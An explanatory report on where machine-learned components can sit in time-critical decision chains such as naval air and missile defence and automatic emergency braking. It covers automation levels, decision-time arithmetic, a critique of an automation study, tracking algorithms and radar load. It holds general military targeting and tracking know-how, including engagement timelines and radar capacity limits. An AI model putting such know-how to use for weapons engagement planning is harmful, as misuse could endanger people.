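# Where machine-learned components can safely sit in time-critical decision chains

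## What a time-critical decision chain is

A time-critical decision chain is an ordered series of steps that has to finish within seconds or minutes. It begins with sensing something and ends with acting on it and checking the result. Air and missile defence is the main example. Cars that brake automatically for pedestrians go through much the same steps, as do systems that keep aircraft from colliding or shut down an industrial plant before it overheats. Armed forces call their version a kill chain. Johnson, Green and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School explain in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (2023) that it is called a chain because using a weapon takes a connected set of decisions and actions from end to end, and an interruption at any stage can break the whole process.

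Engineers have long automated parts of such chains with handwritten rules. A learned component instead gets its behaviour from fitting a model to data. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021), the study behind the 2023 paper, distinguishes handcrafted systems, in which human experts fix which output follows from which input, from learned ones, in which a training algorithm works through example data many times and produces the software that then goes into use. Engineers can read and challenge a handwritten rule, but nobody wrote the rule a learned component follows, and most of the evidence for how it behaves comes from inputs resembling its training data. Less of that evidence applies when the conditions in use differ from the training conditions, a difference engineers call distribution shift.

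### One incoming object, six steps

Suppose a ship's radar picks up something flying towards the ship, at the edge of the radar's range. US forces divide what follows into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* and the joint-service manual *JP 3-60* (2018) define them in nearly the same terms.

Finding the object means getting a detection that meets the commander's criteria for a closer look. Nobody yet knows whether the object matters. The crew may treat it as a potential target, keep watching it, disregard it, or put it on the no-strike list.

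Fixing an object means identifying and locating it accurately enough to act. Operators point more sensors at it, combine the data and estimate how long they have.

The ship must then track the object. A track is the system's running estimate of one object's position and motion, updated with each new detection. The system must assign every detection to the right track, which is called data association and becomes difficult when several objects fly close together. If the ship loses the track, the crew must return to the fix step, and possibly the find step, with less time left.

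People make the decision in the step called "target". Staff check the object against the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may fire) and lists of restricted targets, and they estimate the harm to bystanders. They match the object to an available weapon or countermeasure and obtain approval. According to the U.S. Air Force, this can be the longest of the six steps, and staff can save time by starting it while earlier steps are still running.

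An engagement is the use of a weapon or countermeasure against a particular object, such as shooting down a missile or jamming its guidance. The order has to reach the weapon's operator, who has to understand it. Under *JP 3-60*, identification continues throughout the engagement in case something changes that affects the decision, so there may be a last chance to call it off.

Assessment asks whether the action worked. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise another attempt.

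Both manuals deal largely with attack, where time runs out when the target escapes. In defence, the time available depends on the object's speed and distance. The steps are also less sequential than their names suggest. Johnson and colleagues point out that finding and fixing are continuous, that tracking starts separately for each object, and that only threats proceed to engagement. A ship facing twenty objects therefore has twenty partial chains running at once.

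### The same chain in a car

The decision chain in a car is shorter and has no commander. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a system whose sensors detect an object ahead and measure its speed and distance. If a collision looks imminent, the system warns the driver. It applies the brakes if the driver does not respond, and adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently.

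The military names fit automatic braking well enough. The sensors find something in the road, software fixes it by identifying a pedestrian and their position, and repeated measurements track it. The target step is calculating that a crash is imminent, and the engagement is braking. Assessment is the next measurement, which shows whether the gap is still closing. Recognising a pedestrian in a camera image is a typical job for a learned component.

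Automatic braking is now ordinary equipment. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in December 2026 that all 20 manufacturers in a voluntary scheme had met their pledge to fit it to nearly all US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (*Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026).

Latency is the time from an input arriving at a component to its output being available. A deadline is the latest moment at which that output is still useful. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres every second, so an extra half-second of latency in recognising the pedestrian means the car travels another seven metres first. The deadline for recognising the pedestrian is hard, which means that missing it can cause serious harm. When a deadline is soft, a late answer only loses some of its value, as when a map display refreshes a second late. Whether a component will meet a hard deadline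 has to be judged by its worst-case execution time, the longest the computation can take on the hardware that will run it, because average latency is a poor guide.

### Twenty-eight functions

Six steps are too coarse for deciding where a learned component should go. Burns and colleagues started with a Naval Postgraduate School list of 17 functions for air and missile defence and arrived at 28 after consulting the diagrams in an earlier edition of the joint manual.

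| Step | Functions in the list of Burns and colleagues | What the step passes on, after *JP 3-60* |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Initial detection; detection for damage assessment; re-task detection | Potential targets for a closer look |
| Fix | Define target or threat; characterise; classify; identify; locate; validate detection; disseminate information | Identity, precise location, estimate of the time window |
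| Track | Generate or update track; sort; determine urgency; assess proximity of own forces; validate target or threat | A continuous track and an updated time window |
| Target | Nominate engagement option; prioritise; determine time available; maintain track; select attack option; verify rules of engagement | An approved engagement, with an estimate of collateral damage |
| Engage | Issue order; attack; track weapon; confirm impact; task re-attack | The order and the engagement itself |
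| Assess | Conduct dynamic assessment; evaluate | A first estimate of the result, sometimes with advice to try again |

The finer division has separate entries for determining the time available and verifying the rules of engagement, which the list of 17 did not. It also shows that one component can affect several steps. "Maintain track" belongs to the target step and "track weapon" to the engage step, so an error in tracking software can surface well after the step called "track". The useful unit of analysis is therefore a learned component's placement, which covers the step it serves, what its output feeds, and what stands between that output and an irreversible act. An image classifier is fairly harmless when it sorts recordings after an engagement, but it can do serious harm when a crew uses its label to identify an aircraft as hostile.

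Burns and colleagues then scored how well eight machine-learning methods suited each of the 28 functions, giving +1, 0 or −1 on four criteria: the type of output, the kind of learning that the available data allow, how much explanation the user needs, and the number of input variables. Four fairly simple statistical techniques scored highest (clustering, association rules, linear regression and logistic regression). Neural networks, the usual choice for recognising things in images, did not score highest for any function.

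Johnson and colleagues' scores are weak evidence about where neural networks can safely be used. The team assigned them by its own judgement, and none of the four criteria covers how long a method takes to answer or what happens when the answer is wrong. Yet the team lists a decision's timeline and risk among the factors that affect automation, and observes that riskier functions often require a person.

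### Who decides, and who can stop it

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the standard ten-level scale for describing how much a machine does. When choosing how to respond to the object approaching the ship, an officer at level 1 decides and acts without help from the computer. At level 3 the computer narrows the options to a few, perhaps two interceptors and a decoy. At level 5 it proposes one option and carries it out if the officer approves. At level 7 it acts by itself and then informs the officer. At level 10 it decides and acts by itself and ignores the officer.

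The distinction that matters most for authority is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, called consent, the machine acts only after a person approves. At level 6, called veto, the machine acts unless a person stops it within a limited time. The two levels may produce the same result when the officer is attentive and has time to think. But if the officer doesn't respond because they are busy, confused or out of contact, the machine fires under veto and holds fire under consent.

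Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished four steps, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A ship's radar processing may run with no human involvement while the decision to fire stays at level 5. They also warned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them, so a change at one step can alter the job of the person at the next.

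The scale ranks how much say a person has. It has no level for one machine checking another, though that may be the only check there is time for in a fast chain, so it helps to describe a learned component by one of four roles.

A machine-learned component may supply information, such as a track or an identity label, which a person or a written rule then uses. It may recommend an action that needs someone's consent. It may act under a guard, where its output leads to action unless something independent intervenes. The guard can be a person with a veto or run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor watches the component and switches control to a verified fallback when needed. Or the component may act alone, with nothing between its output and the action.

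Supplying information is often the least consequential role in a decision chain. But if a component labels something "hostile" and everyone downstream relies on that label without time to check it, the component has in effect made the decision, even if someone else formally has that authority.

### Wrong, late, and past correcting

Three questions apply to every placement. What happens if the output is wrong? What happens if it is late? What can still correct it?

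The car's pedestrian recogniser may miss a person, or it may detect one who is not there and make the car brake hard in front of a lorry. NHTSA therefore included a requirement on false activation as well as one on avoiding collisions. If a correct output arrives late, the car may still hit the pedestrian. The next camera frame or a driver who heeds the warning can correct an error, but only while the car still has room to stop.

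Many machines can safely stop when in doubt, as a lift does when its door sensor is faulty, but in defence, holding fire can also be dangerous. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Defense Department's investigation, as Burns and colleagues summarise it, attributed the shootdown to the misidentification of the airliner as a military aircraft, together with communications failure, inexperience and stress. A little over a year earlier, also in the Persian Gulf, an Iraqi aircraft had fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark, which did not shoot back, and 37 of the crew died. A stricter habit of holding fire might have saved the airliner, but it would not have helped the Stark.

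In its doctrine, the U.S. Air Force tells commanders to weigh the risk to non-combatants and friendly forces against the risk of not attacking in time. *JP 3-60* contains a similar instruction.

Road safety has a similar problem. NHTSA wrote its automatic emergency braking rule for crashes in which drivers brake too weakly or not at all, and estimated that it would save at least 362 lives a year. In late November 2026 the agency proposed moving the compliance date from September 2029 to September 2031. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the agency's administrator as saying that the technology had progressed less than expected and that carmakers needed time to make it reliable. A safety group replied that the delay would itself endanger road users, which is also a legitimate concern.

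In these chains, a late output has the same effect as no output, which is usually that the system does not act. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what the system will do when a learned component gives no output or an uncertain one, and has to justify that default as carefully as the component itself.

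## How the available time is calculated and divided

The deadline in a defensive chain begins as a distance. An incoming object has to travel from the point where a sensor first detects it to the last point where stopping it still protects the ship. Dividing that distance by the closing speed, the rate at which the gap between object and ship shrinks, gives the time for the whole defence. Launching an interceptor and flying it to the meeting point use up part of this, and the crew and their machines have the rest:

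*decision time = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ closing speed − launch delay − interceptor flight time*

Everything between the first detection and the order to fire has to fit into the decision time, including radar processing, messages between computers, identification and any human deliberation. The formula includes a minimum intercept range because debris from an object hit very close to the ship can still do damage, and because an interceptor needs some distance to steer.

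### Sixty-five seconds, or fourteen

The curve of the Earth usually limits how far away a radar can detect an object flying low over the sea, because radar waves travel in nearly straight lines. For a radar *h* metres above the sea, the horizon is about 4.12 × √*h* kilometres away, allowing for the slight downward bending of the beam in the atmosphere. The object's own height adds a second distance, given by the same formula. A radar at 20 metres contributes 18.4 km and an object at 5 metres contributes 9.2 km, so the radar can first detect the object at about 28 km.

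Suppose the ship has to intercept the object at least 5 km away. The interceptor leaves three seconds after the order and takes eight seconds to fly the 5 km. These round numbers are illustrative and don't describe any particular weapon.

| | Object at 300 m/s | Object at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the horizon to 5 km | 76 s | 25 s |
| Launch delay | 3 s | 3 s |
| Interceptor flight | 8 s | 8 s |
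| Decision time | about 65 s | about 14 s |

Tripling an object's speed cuts the decision time to less than a quarter, because launch and flight still take eleven seconds.

Both results are upper limits. A small object at the horizon may return an echo too weak to detect, or its echo may be lost among reflections from the waves. Starting a track also takes more than one echo. If a rotating radar scans each direction every two seconds and the tracking software needs three detections to start a track, later steps have no track to use until four seconds after the first detection.

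The formula also helps in deciding what to improve, and in these examples raising the sensor adds far more time than speeding up the software. Raising the radar from 20 to 40 metres adds 7.6 km of range and about 25 seconds of decision time against the slower object. Cutting an image classifier's latency from 0.5 to 0.05 seconds adds only 0.45 seconds. According to the Washington think tank CSIS (2021), a sensor ten feet above the ground can detect a target flying at 300 feet from about 25 nautical miles (46 km). The same sensor has a range of 144 nautical miles on a tethered balloon at 10,000 feet and about 323 on an aircraft at 60,000 feet. With the other assumptions of the worked case unchanged, moving the sensor from the ground to the balloon raises the decision time against a 300 m/s object from about two minutes to about fourteen.

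The same arithmetic shows whether there is time to correct a miss. If the crew want to see the result of the first interception, spend five seconds assessing it, and still be able to launch again, the first interception has to happen about 10 km out. This reduces the decision time against the slower object from 65 seconds to about 41. Against the faster object, even an instantaneous assessment would come too late for a second decision.

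Time spent identifying an object leaves less time to respond to it. *National Cruise Missile Defense*, a 2021 report from the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), considers cruise missiles flying low towards American cities and bases. Many civilian aircraft share that airspace, so defenders would have to positively identify an object as a threat before firing. CBO concluded that any delay in identification would seriously weaken the defence, and that even advanced battle management systems might struggle to respond in time.

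Slow objects can leave just as little time if sensors detect them late. CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, published in July 2026, puts the range of equipment that detects a drone's radio link at about 2.5 miles and the range of the matching jammers at about 1.5 miles. A drone flying at 30 m/s covers the mile between them in 54 seconds. The defender can deliberate for those 54 seconds without losing any jamming time, because the drone is still out of the jammer's range. Deliberating longer reduces the time left to jam the drone before it is close enough to carry out its mission. Jammers also take time to work, and a laser has to stay on a drone for tens of seconds, so for these weapons the time to take effect replaces interceptor flight time in the formula.

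In a car, braking distance takes the place of the minimum intercept range. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its camera can recognise a pedestrian 40 metres away, hard braking needs about 12 metres. The remaining 28 metres leave two seconds for recognising the pedestrian, deciding to brake and building up pressure in the brakes. At 100 km/h the braking distance is about 48 metres, which is more than the 40 metres available, so no time is left. Because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, the available time shrinks faster as speed rises than it does for the ship.

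### Seventeen steps and one deadline

Engineers then have to divide the total time among the steps. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a master's project at the Naval Postgraduate School, does this for a complete chain. Its model has 17 decision steps, from collecting data to authorising a second attack, and 19 supporting activities by sensors, networks and weapons. The supporting activities add only about six seconds in total. In the model, a defence succeeds if the chain finishes before a single incoming threat arrives.

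The team built three scenarios from published ranges and speeds. In the slowest, an early-warning radar detects a drone 58.65 minutes before it arrives. In the middle scenario, the same kind of radar detects a much faster missile, and the defenders have 9.72 minutes. In the fastest, a ship's radar detects a missile 1.51 minutes before it arrives.

Jones and colleagues had no measurements of how long people or machines take over each step, so they estimated these times from the durations of the scenarios. They assumed that people without any automation could cope with the slowest scenario, divided its duration by 17, and got about 3.43 minutes per step at level 1 of the ten-level scale. Dividing the duration of the fastest scenario by 17 gave 0.09 minutes, roughly five seconds, per step at level 10. They joined these two values with a curve that is nearly flat from level 1 to 3, falls in a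 straight line from 3 to 8, and is nearly flat again up to 10. On this curve, a step at level 7 takes 0.86 minutes.

For the middle scenario, the team set each step's level of automation according to risk. They scored each step from 1 to 5 on both how likely automation was to go wrong and how bad the consequences would be, then used a matrix from NASA's risk guidelines to convert each pair of scores into a single value. Steps with a value below 6 received automation level 10, those below 12 level 7, those below 20 level 5, and the rest level 3. Collecting data scored 1 on both, so the machine could do it alone. Selecting an attack option scored 4 on both, so the computer could only offer a few options for a person to choose from.

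The next table totals the results. The times for levels 3 and 5 are estimates from the shape of the curve, which puts level 3 close to level 1's 3.43 minutes and level 5 halfway between levels 3 and 7.

| Level | Steps | Minutes per step | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Collect data; initial detection; identify emerging target; request information; update track; nominate options; issue orders | 0.09 | 0.63 |
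| 7 | Classify; locate; validate detection; validate target; assess target status | 0.86 | 4.30 |
| 5 | Prioritise target; attack target; authorise re-attack | about 2.1 | about 6.4 |
| 3 | Assess proximity of own forces; select attack option | about 3.4 | about 6.9 |
| All | 17 steps | | about 18 |

The twelve most automated steps take 4.93 minutes. That leaves 4.79 minutes for the five steps in which people take part most, which need about 13 minutes in total. The defence failed in all 1,000 runs of the simulation. The missile always arrived during the selection of an attack option, which fits the estimates in the table, since the earlier steps add up to about 9.5 minutes.

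Jones and colleagues then raised the automation of six steps, from levels between 3 and 7 to levels between 6 and 10. All 1,000 runs now succeeded, in an average of 8.08 minutes. The six included every step the team had rated moderate or high risk, and one of them was attacking the target. Above level 5, the system does not need a person's consent to act, so no step in the version that met the deadline waited for approval. The team concluded that defenders would probably have to tolerate more risk to respond in time.

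In the fastest scenario, every step ran at level 10 and the defence succeeded in 835 of 1,000 runs. Results were similar in further runs with other assumptions about how step times vary, where the chain beat the fastest missile only when automation saved more than about 97% of the time unaided people would take.

### Fourteen missing minutes

Two of the study's three deadlines follow from its own figures, but the 9.72 minutes in the middle scenario does not. A radar range of 4,828 km divided by the drone's speed of 82.32 km per minute gives 58.65 minutes, and 310 km divided by 205.8 km per minute gives 1.51 minutes. In the middle scenario, the range is again 4,828 km and the missile travels at 205.8 km per minute, which gives about 23.5 minutes. A deadline of 9.72 minutes would mean detecting the missile at about 2,000 km, but the study's tables don't list that distance as the missile's range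 or as the reach of any sensor.

The risk-based allocation would have fitted within 23.5 minutes, whatever the estimates for levels 3 and 5. Even if all five of the slower steps took the full 3.43 minutes of an unaided person, the chain would finish in about 22 minutes. The study's most striking result, that a defence which respects the risk ratings comes too late, therefore depends on a number that looks like a mistake. A real deadline could be shorter than 18 minutes, as it is in the fastest scenario and in both columns of the ship example, but the argument for giving up consent would then have to be based on that deadline.

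The success rates in the other two scenarios are less informative than they look. People succeeded in every run of the slow scenario because the team had set their speed by dividing up the time available in that scenario. The 83.5% success rate in the fast scenario mostly reflects the effect of random variation on a chain with almost no slack, since the team had again derived the step times from the deadline. It is not evidence that a machine can classify a target, or choose a response to it, in five seconds.

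Jones and colleagues let each step run up to 10% faster or slower than its usual time, which is probably too little variation. If the 17 steps vary independently, their variations largely cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total in the fast scenario is only about 0.9 seconds. But real delays often share a cause. An overloaded network slows every step that sends a message, and if all 17 steps ran 10% slower than usual, the chain would finish nine seconds late.

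Giving every step the same amount of time also means, oddly, that filling in an order takes as long as choosing a weapon. The team's test found that observation had the greatest influence on the total time, and they proposed it as a leading candidate for automation. But observation covers seven of the 17 equal steps, so this result was inevitable. The model also runs the steps one after another, although US doctrine lets staff begin choosing a response while identification is still going on. When steps overlap, the total time depends on the longest path through them, and speeding up a step outside that path saves no time.

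Several simplifications make the defender's position look better than it would be. The simulated sensors always detect the threat at their maximum range, and every interception succeeds. Threats fly in straight lines at constant speed. The model allows one second for a weapon to engage and counts the time until the threat arrives, so it leaves out the interceptor's flight time and the minimum intercept range. Adding back just the eleven seconds from the ship example would use up an eighth of the time available in the fastest scenario.

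The risk scores are the team's own judgement, and some are hard to accept. Classifying the target received a 1 for likelihood of error, the lowest possible score, though misidentification was central to the loss of Iran Air Flight 655. That score put classification at level 7, where the machine assigns the label and the operator is informed only afterwards. None of the 17 steps is a check of the rules of engagement, so the model includes no time for one.

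The study is also less informative about learned components than its title suggests, because most of the techniques that Jones and colleagues matched to the steps are hand-coded, such as chains of if-then rules. For five of the 17 steps, they proposed simple triggers that run when an earlier step finishes. Such a trigger can remove minutes of waiting without machine learning, and engineers can test it far more easily than a trained model.

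Jones and colleagues acknowledged many of these limits. They called their straight-line treatment of missile flight an over-simplification, and they recommended measuring how long people take, drawing a separate time curve for each step, having users assign the risk ratings and simulating several threats at once. The method is still useful for setting targets, because dividing the deadline among the steps shows what each would have to achieve. Someone then has to measure whether the people and machines can meet those targets, which the study did not do.

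### Waiting for evidence

A more recent simulation, *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026), measured where the time in a chain went. In the scenario, two drones and a ground vehicle defended a stretch of coast against a small drone. The simulated drones ran real autopilot software, and the system used radar, a radio receiver, microphones and a camera to detect the intruder. It classed the intruder as a candidate once the radar and radio readings agreed, and as a confirmed threat once the camera readings agreed as well. A human supervisor then had to authorise a response. For the basic measurements, the team set the supervisor's delay to zero so that the results covered only the machinery.

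Over 20 runs, the chain took an average of 12.16 seconds from the first observation to an authorised mission. Comparing the radar and radio reports took less than a millisecond of that. Nearly all the rest was waiting for the intruder to fly into view of one sensor after another:

| Event | Average seconds after the first observation |
|---|---|
| Microphones detect the intruder | 0 |
| Radio receiver detects it | 6.77 |
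| Radar detects it | 10.87 |
| Radar and radio reports make it a candidate | 11.07 |
| Camera detects it | 12.01 |
| Threat confirmed and mission released | 12.16 |

The mission came about 0.15 seconds after the camera's first detection, so faster computing could have saved roughly that much at most. Widening the camera's view would have gained about one second, after which the radar would have been the last sensor to report. Extending the radar's coverage as well would have gained about four more seconds, until the radio receiver became the limit. When the intruder came from behind or from the far east, the camera never saw it and the system did not confirm a threat in any of the 40 runs, which faster processing could not have changed.

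The 12 seconds also depends on when the clock starts. The microphones detected the intruder first but played no part in confirming it. When Borghoff and colleagues switched them off, the measured latency fell to 5.38 seconds because the clock started later, but the defence responded no sooner. A latency figure therefore means little without its start and end points, and a supplier could reduce it considerably by choosing a later start.

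The team also varied how long the supervisor took to decide. Every run still led to a mission when the delay was 5 or 10 seconds after the threat was first confirmed, but none did when it was 20 seconds. The 20-second runs failed because the evidence had expired, although the intruder had not yet won. The camera kept the intruder in view for about 8.5 seconds, and the designers had made each confirmation valid for 10 seconds, so the supervisor had about 18.5 seconds in all. The validity period therefore creates a second kind of deadline, one that the designers choose. A longer period would give people more time to think but would let them act on older information. Borghoff and colleagues recommend considering the expected decision time when setting it, not just the rate at which the sensors report.

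They also found that their software made evidence look newer than it was, because it stamped each confirmed threat with the time of confirmation instead of the time of the camera image. A confirmation therefore received its full ten seconds even when the image was already up to two seconds old.

The simulation cannot show that learned components are fast enough, because it did not run any to recognise the drone. Instead, it used the drone's true position to calculate what the sensors would have detected. The time of under a millisecond covers comparing finished reports, and a neural network that finds a drone in a camera image would add its own worst-case execution time.

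The intruder's speed also affects how the time is divided. The intruder flew at 6 m/s across a scene 400 metres wide. An object flying at 300 m/s would pass the same sensor boundaries fifty times faster, cutting the 12 seconds of waiting to about a quarter of a second. The radar's modelled latency of 0.2 seconds would then be almost as long as the wait. Faster computing can therefore help considerably against a fast object that all the sensors can already see, but it helps little against a slow drone near the edge of a camera's view.

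### Five seconds at most, two preferred

Buyers usually express their share of the time budget as a latency limit. For example, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, set one in its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals that closed in September 2026. DIU wants AI-based software that combines radar, satellite imagery, video and intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. Results must be ready for display or query within five seconds of the data arriving, and DIU would prefer two. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, connects the request with the high speeds, short timelines and unclear sensor data that missile-defence operators face.

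Five seconds is less than 1% of a ten-minute chain. In the ship example, it would be 8% of the decision time against the slower object and more than a third against the faster one. The limit seems reasonable for tracking missiles over long distances, which is closer to what DIU has in mind, but the same software would be a poor fit for a ship's last line of defence.

The limit runs from when the data arrive to when the result is available. It excludes the wait for a sensor to detect anything, which took up almost all the time in the drone simulation, and the time an operator needs to read the result. DIU also wants the software to feed other machines directly and to support workflows with or without a person in them. The same five-second-old picture could therefore inform an analyst in one installation and trigger an automated response in another, where nobody would have a chance to notice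 that it was out of date.

DIU expects 20 to 30 megabytes of data per minute in normal operation and bursts of up to 5 gigabytes, around 200 times as much. It lists proven latency below two seconds during such bursts as an advantage for a bid, not a basic requirement. A large attack is one of the likelier causes of a burst, so a supplier's average latency on quiet days would be a poor guide to how old the picture will be when someone has to act on it.

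## Tracking many objects at once

A large attack puts load on the tracking software first. The software has to update every track once per radar scan or camera frame, and identification, the choice of weapon and firing all depend on those tracks.

### One cycle of the loop

Each cycle starts with detection. A radar receives echoes from aircraft and missiles, but also echoes from waves, rain, birds and land, called clutter. The detector compares each echo with its surroundings and passes on a list of those that stand out, with their positions and sometimes their speeds. The list does not show which object each detection came from.

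The software then predicts where every existing track should be by now. Suppose the object approaching the ship was 20,000 metres away at the last scan and closing at 300 m/s, and the radar scans every two seconds. The predicted distance is 19,400 metres. The object may have changed speed, so the prediction has a standard deviation of, say, 60 metres. If the radar's measurement has a standard deviation of 30 metres, the difference between prediction and measurement has a standard deviation of about 67 metres.

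Gating uses that spread to discard implausible matches. A gate of three standard deviations accepts only detections within about 200 metres of the prediction, which leaves a short list of candidates for each track. If the object turns sharply and its real detection falls outside the gate, the rest of the cycle runs without that detection.

The next step, data association, is trivial when each gate contains one detection and hard when gates overlap. Nearest-neighbour methods give each track the closest detection. Optimal assignment chooses the set of pairs with the smallest total distance, using each detection at most once. *State Estimation* (2026) describes joint probabilistic data association, which updates a track with an average of all its candidate detections, weighted by their probability. Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps several complete sets of pairings and drops the less likely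 ones as more detections arrive.

The matched detection goes to a filter, which combines it with the prediction. Most trackers use some form of the Kalman filter. For a single distance, its update has three lines:

*gain = prediction variance ÷ (prediction variance + measurement variance)*

*new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)*

*new variance = (1 − gain) × prediction variance*

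In the example, the variances are 60² and 30², so the gain is 0.8. If the radar measures 19,450 metres, the estimate moves four-fifths of the way from the prediction to the measurement, to 19,440 metres, and the standard deviation falls to about 27 metres. The full filter uses vectors and matrices instead of single numbers, so a position measurement also corrects the estimated speed. Before the next scan, the software moves the estimate forward again and enlarges its variance to allow for manoeuvres.

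The cycle ends with starting and dropping tracks. Detections that match no track may come from new objects or from clutter, so the software waits for confirmation. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (Lu, Gursoy and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard rule that starts a track after three matching detections in four scans. If the radar detects an object on 90% of scans, the object has about a 95% chance of meeting that rule in its first four scans. At a 50% detection rate, the chance is 31%. The software usually drops a track after several misses in a row. Three misses in a row happen by chance one time in a thousand at a 90% detection rate, and one time in eight at 50%.

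### What the next measurement repairs

Suppose the object is at 19,400 metres, but data association picks a clutter echo at 19,580 metres. The update moves the estimate to 19,544 metres, which is wrong by 144 metres, while the filter reports a standard deviation of 27 metres. The measurement does not appear in the formula for the new variance, so the filter reports the same standard deviation whether the detection is right or wrong.

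If the next detection is correct and the gain is again 0.8, this error falls to 29 metres, and to 6 metres one scan later. But if the filter also estimates speed, that estimate will be wrong too. If this puts the next prediction more than 200 metres off, the correct detection falls outside the gate and the software may lose the object.

*The Kalman Evolve* (Saketos and Xiao, 2026) proves a bound that separates fading errors from persistent ones. The effect of a wrong starting estimate shrinks by a constant factor at every step, but a motion model that doesn't fit the object adds new error each time, so the total never falls to zero. The proof assumes that the motion itself shrinks errors, which isn't true of an object flying at constant speed, where only the measurements shrink them.

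Assigning a neighbouring object's detection to a track can do more lasting damage than assigning it clutter. When two aircraft cross, their tracks can swap detections, and each track then follows the other aircraft. Every later measurement fits well, so the positions stay accurate while the identities are wrong. If the crew had already labelled one track as hostile, that label is now attached to the wrong aircraft.

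| Error in one cycle | Effect on later cycles | Does the next measurement repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random measurement error | Slightly wrong estimate | Mostly |
| One missed detection | Wider gate at the next scan | Yes, unless the object has left the gate |
| One clutter echo accepted | Estimate pulled to one side | Usually, within two or three scans |
| Wrong motion model | Estimate lags whenever the object turns | Only in part, because the error returns each cycle |
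| Reported uncertainty too small | Gate too narrow for the correct detection | Not once the gate excludes that detection |
| Two tracks exchange objects | Right positions, wrong identities | No |
| Radar never looks in that direction | No track at all | No, because there is no measurement |

### Fifty tracks and no time to search

Many military radars steer their beam electronically and can choose where to look next. Each look takes a certain time, the dwell, and the radar has to repeat it after a revisit interval. The share of the radar's time that tracking uses is therefore

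*radar load = sum over all tracks of (dwell ÷ revisit interval)*

and it cannot exceed 1. A 20 ms dwell once a second takes 2% of the radar's time, so 50 such tracks use all of it and leave none to search for new objects. Reserving 30% for search reduces the limit to 35 tracks. Distance makes this harder. In the radar model that Lu and colleagues use, the strength of an echo relative to noise grows in proportion to the dwell and falls with the fourth power of distance. An object twice as far away needs sixteen times the dwell for an equally good measurement, which turns 20 ms into 320.

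The computing load grows faster than the number of objects. According to *Track-to-Track Association for Collective Perception based on Stochastic Optimization* (2025), greedy matching takes time proportional to the square of the number of tracks. Optimal assignment takes time proportional to the cube of the number of objects, so doubling the objects multiplies the work by eight. *GenTrack3* (2026) identifies the full table of track–detection distances as the obstacle to real-time use and splits it into smaller local problems.

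The work grows faster for methods that keep several hypotheses. Ten detections can pair with ten tracks in 3.6 million ways, and twenty with twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Gating removes most of these pairings, and the software discards all but the most likely of the rest. *GPU-GLMB* (Balakrishnan, Barik and colleagues, 2025) measured how long the computation takes even after such pruning. It simulated a convoy of up to 20 vehicles by copying a real vehicle's GPS track, with five detections per vehicle and no clutter, and allowed 0.1 seconds per update. With five or more vehicles, a server's ordinary processor took longer than that on average. A small graphics processor of the kind that fits in a vehicle met the limit only with a few vehicles and five hypotheses, a setting in which the tracker counted objects less accurately. A large server graphics processor met it "almost always", even with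 20 vehicles and 100 hypotheses, but that would not satisfy a hard deadline.

Better mathematics can help as much as better hardware. *PiVoT* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tracker that uses faster approximations and needs no training data, and compares it with a leading multiple-hypothesis method. With 4 to 10 objects, the multiple-hypothesis method took 0.18 seconds to process each second of data. With 42 to 99 objects in heavy clutter, it took 40 seconds, while the new tracker took 0.30 seconds and had about half the error. In a separate simulation with light clutter and object sizes given in advance, the new tracker followed up to 1,036 objects on a laptop, taking 0.67 seconds per step.

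### Twenty times the delay

A computer that is fast enough on average can still fall behind. In the simplest queueing model, updates arrive at random and processing times vary randomly around a mean. The average delay, including processing, is then

*mean delay = 1 ÷ (updates the computer can process per second − updates arriving per second)*

If the computer can process 100 updates a second, the mean delay is 50 ms at 80 arrivals a second, 100 ms at 90, 200 ms at 95 and one second at 99. Going from 80 to 99 arrivals a second adds about a quarter more traffic but makes the mean delay twenty times longer. In the same model, one update in a hundred takes more than 4.6 times the mean delay, or more than 0.23 seconds at 80 arrivals a second and 4.6 seconds at 99. If 200 updates a second arrive for five seconds, 500 are waiting at the end, and the computer needs another five seconds to finish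 processing them.

Delay also creates more work. An object at 300 m/s flies 300 metres during a one-second delay, so the software has to predict further ahead and use a wider gate. Wider gates contain more candidates, which take longer to sort out.

A learned component's latency should be tested under load. If the component adds 2 ms to a processing time of 10 ms, the increase hardly matters on an idle computer, but it cuts capacity from 100 to 83 updates a second. At 80 arrivals a second, the mean delay rises from 50 to 300 ms.

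### Learning to ignore clutter

A learned component can be the detector at the start of the loop. *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) compared a neural network with a classical detector that adjusts its threshold to the background, both aiming for at most one false alarm in 1,000. With a basic set of training examples, the network did worse than the classical detector. It did clearly better once the developers added empty recordings, contrasting examples and echoes of reduced bandwidth, but it still generalised poorly to faint echoes with disturbed frequencies.

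Such blind spots are more dangerous than their share of detections suggests. The rule of three detections in four scans works well when misses are independent, because an object missed in one scan will probably be detected in the next. But if a network fails to recognise one kind of echo, it will probably fail again on the next scan. The software then never starts a track, so later steps in the chain have no track to correct.

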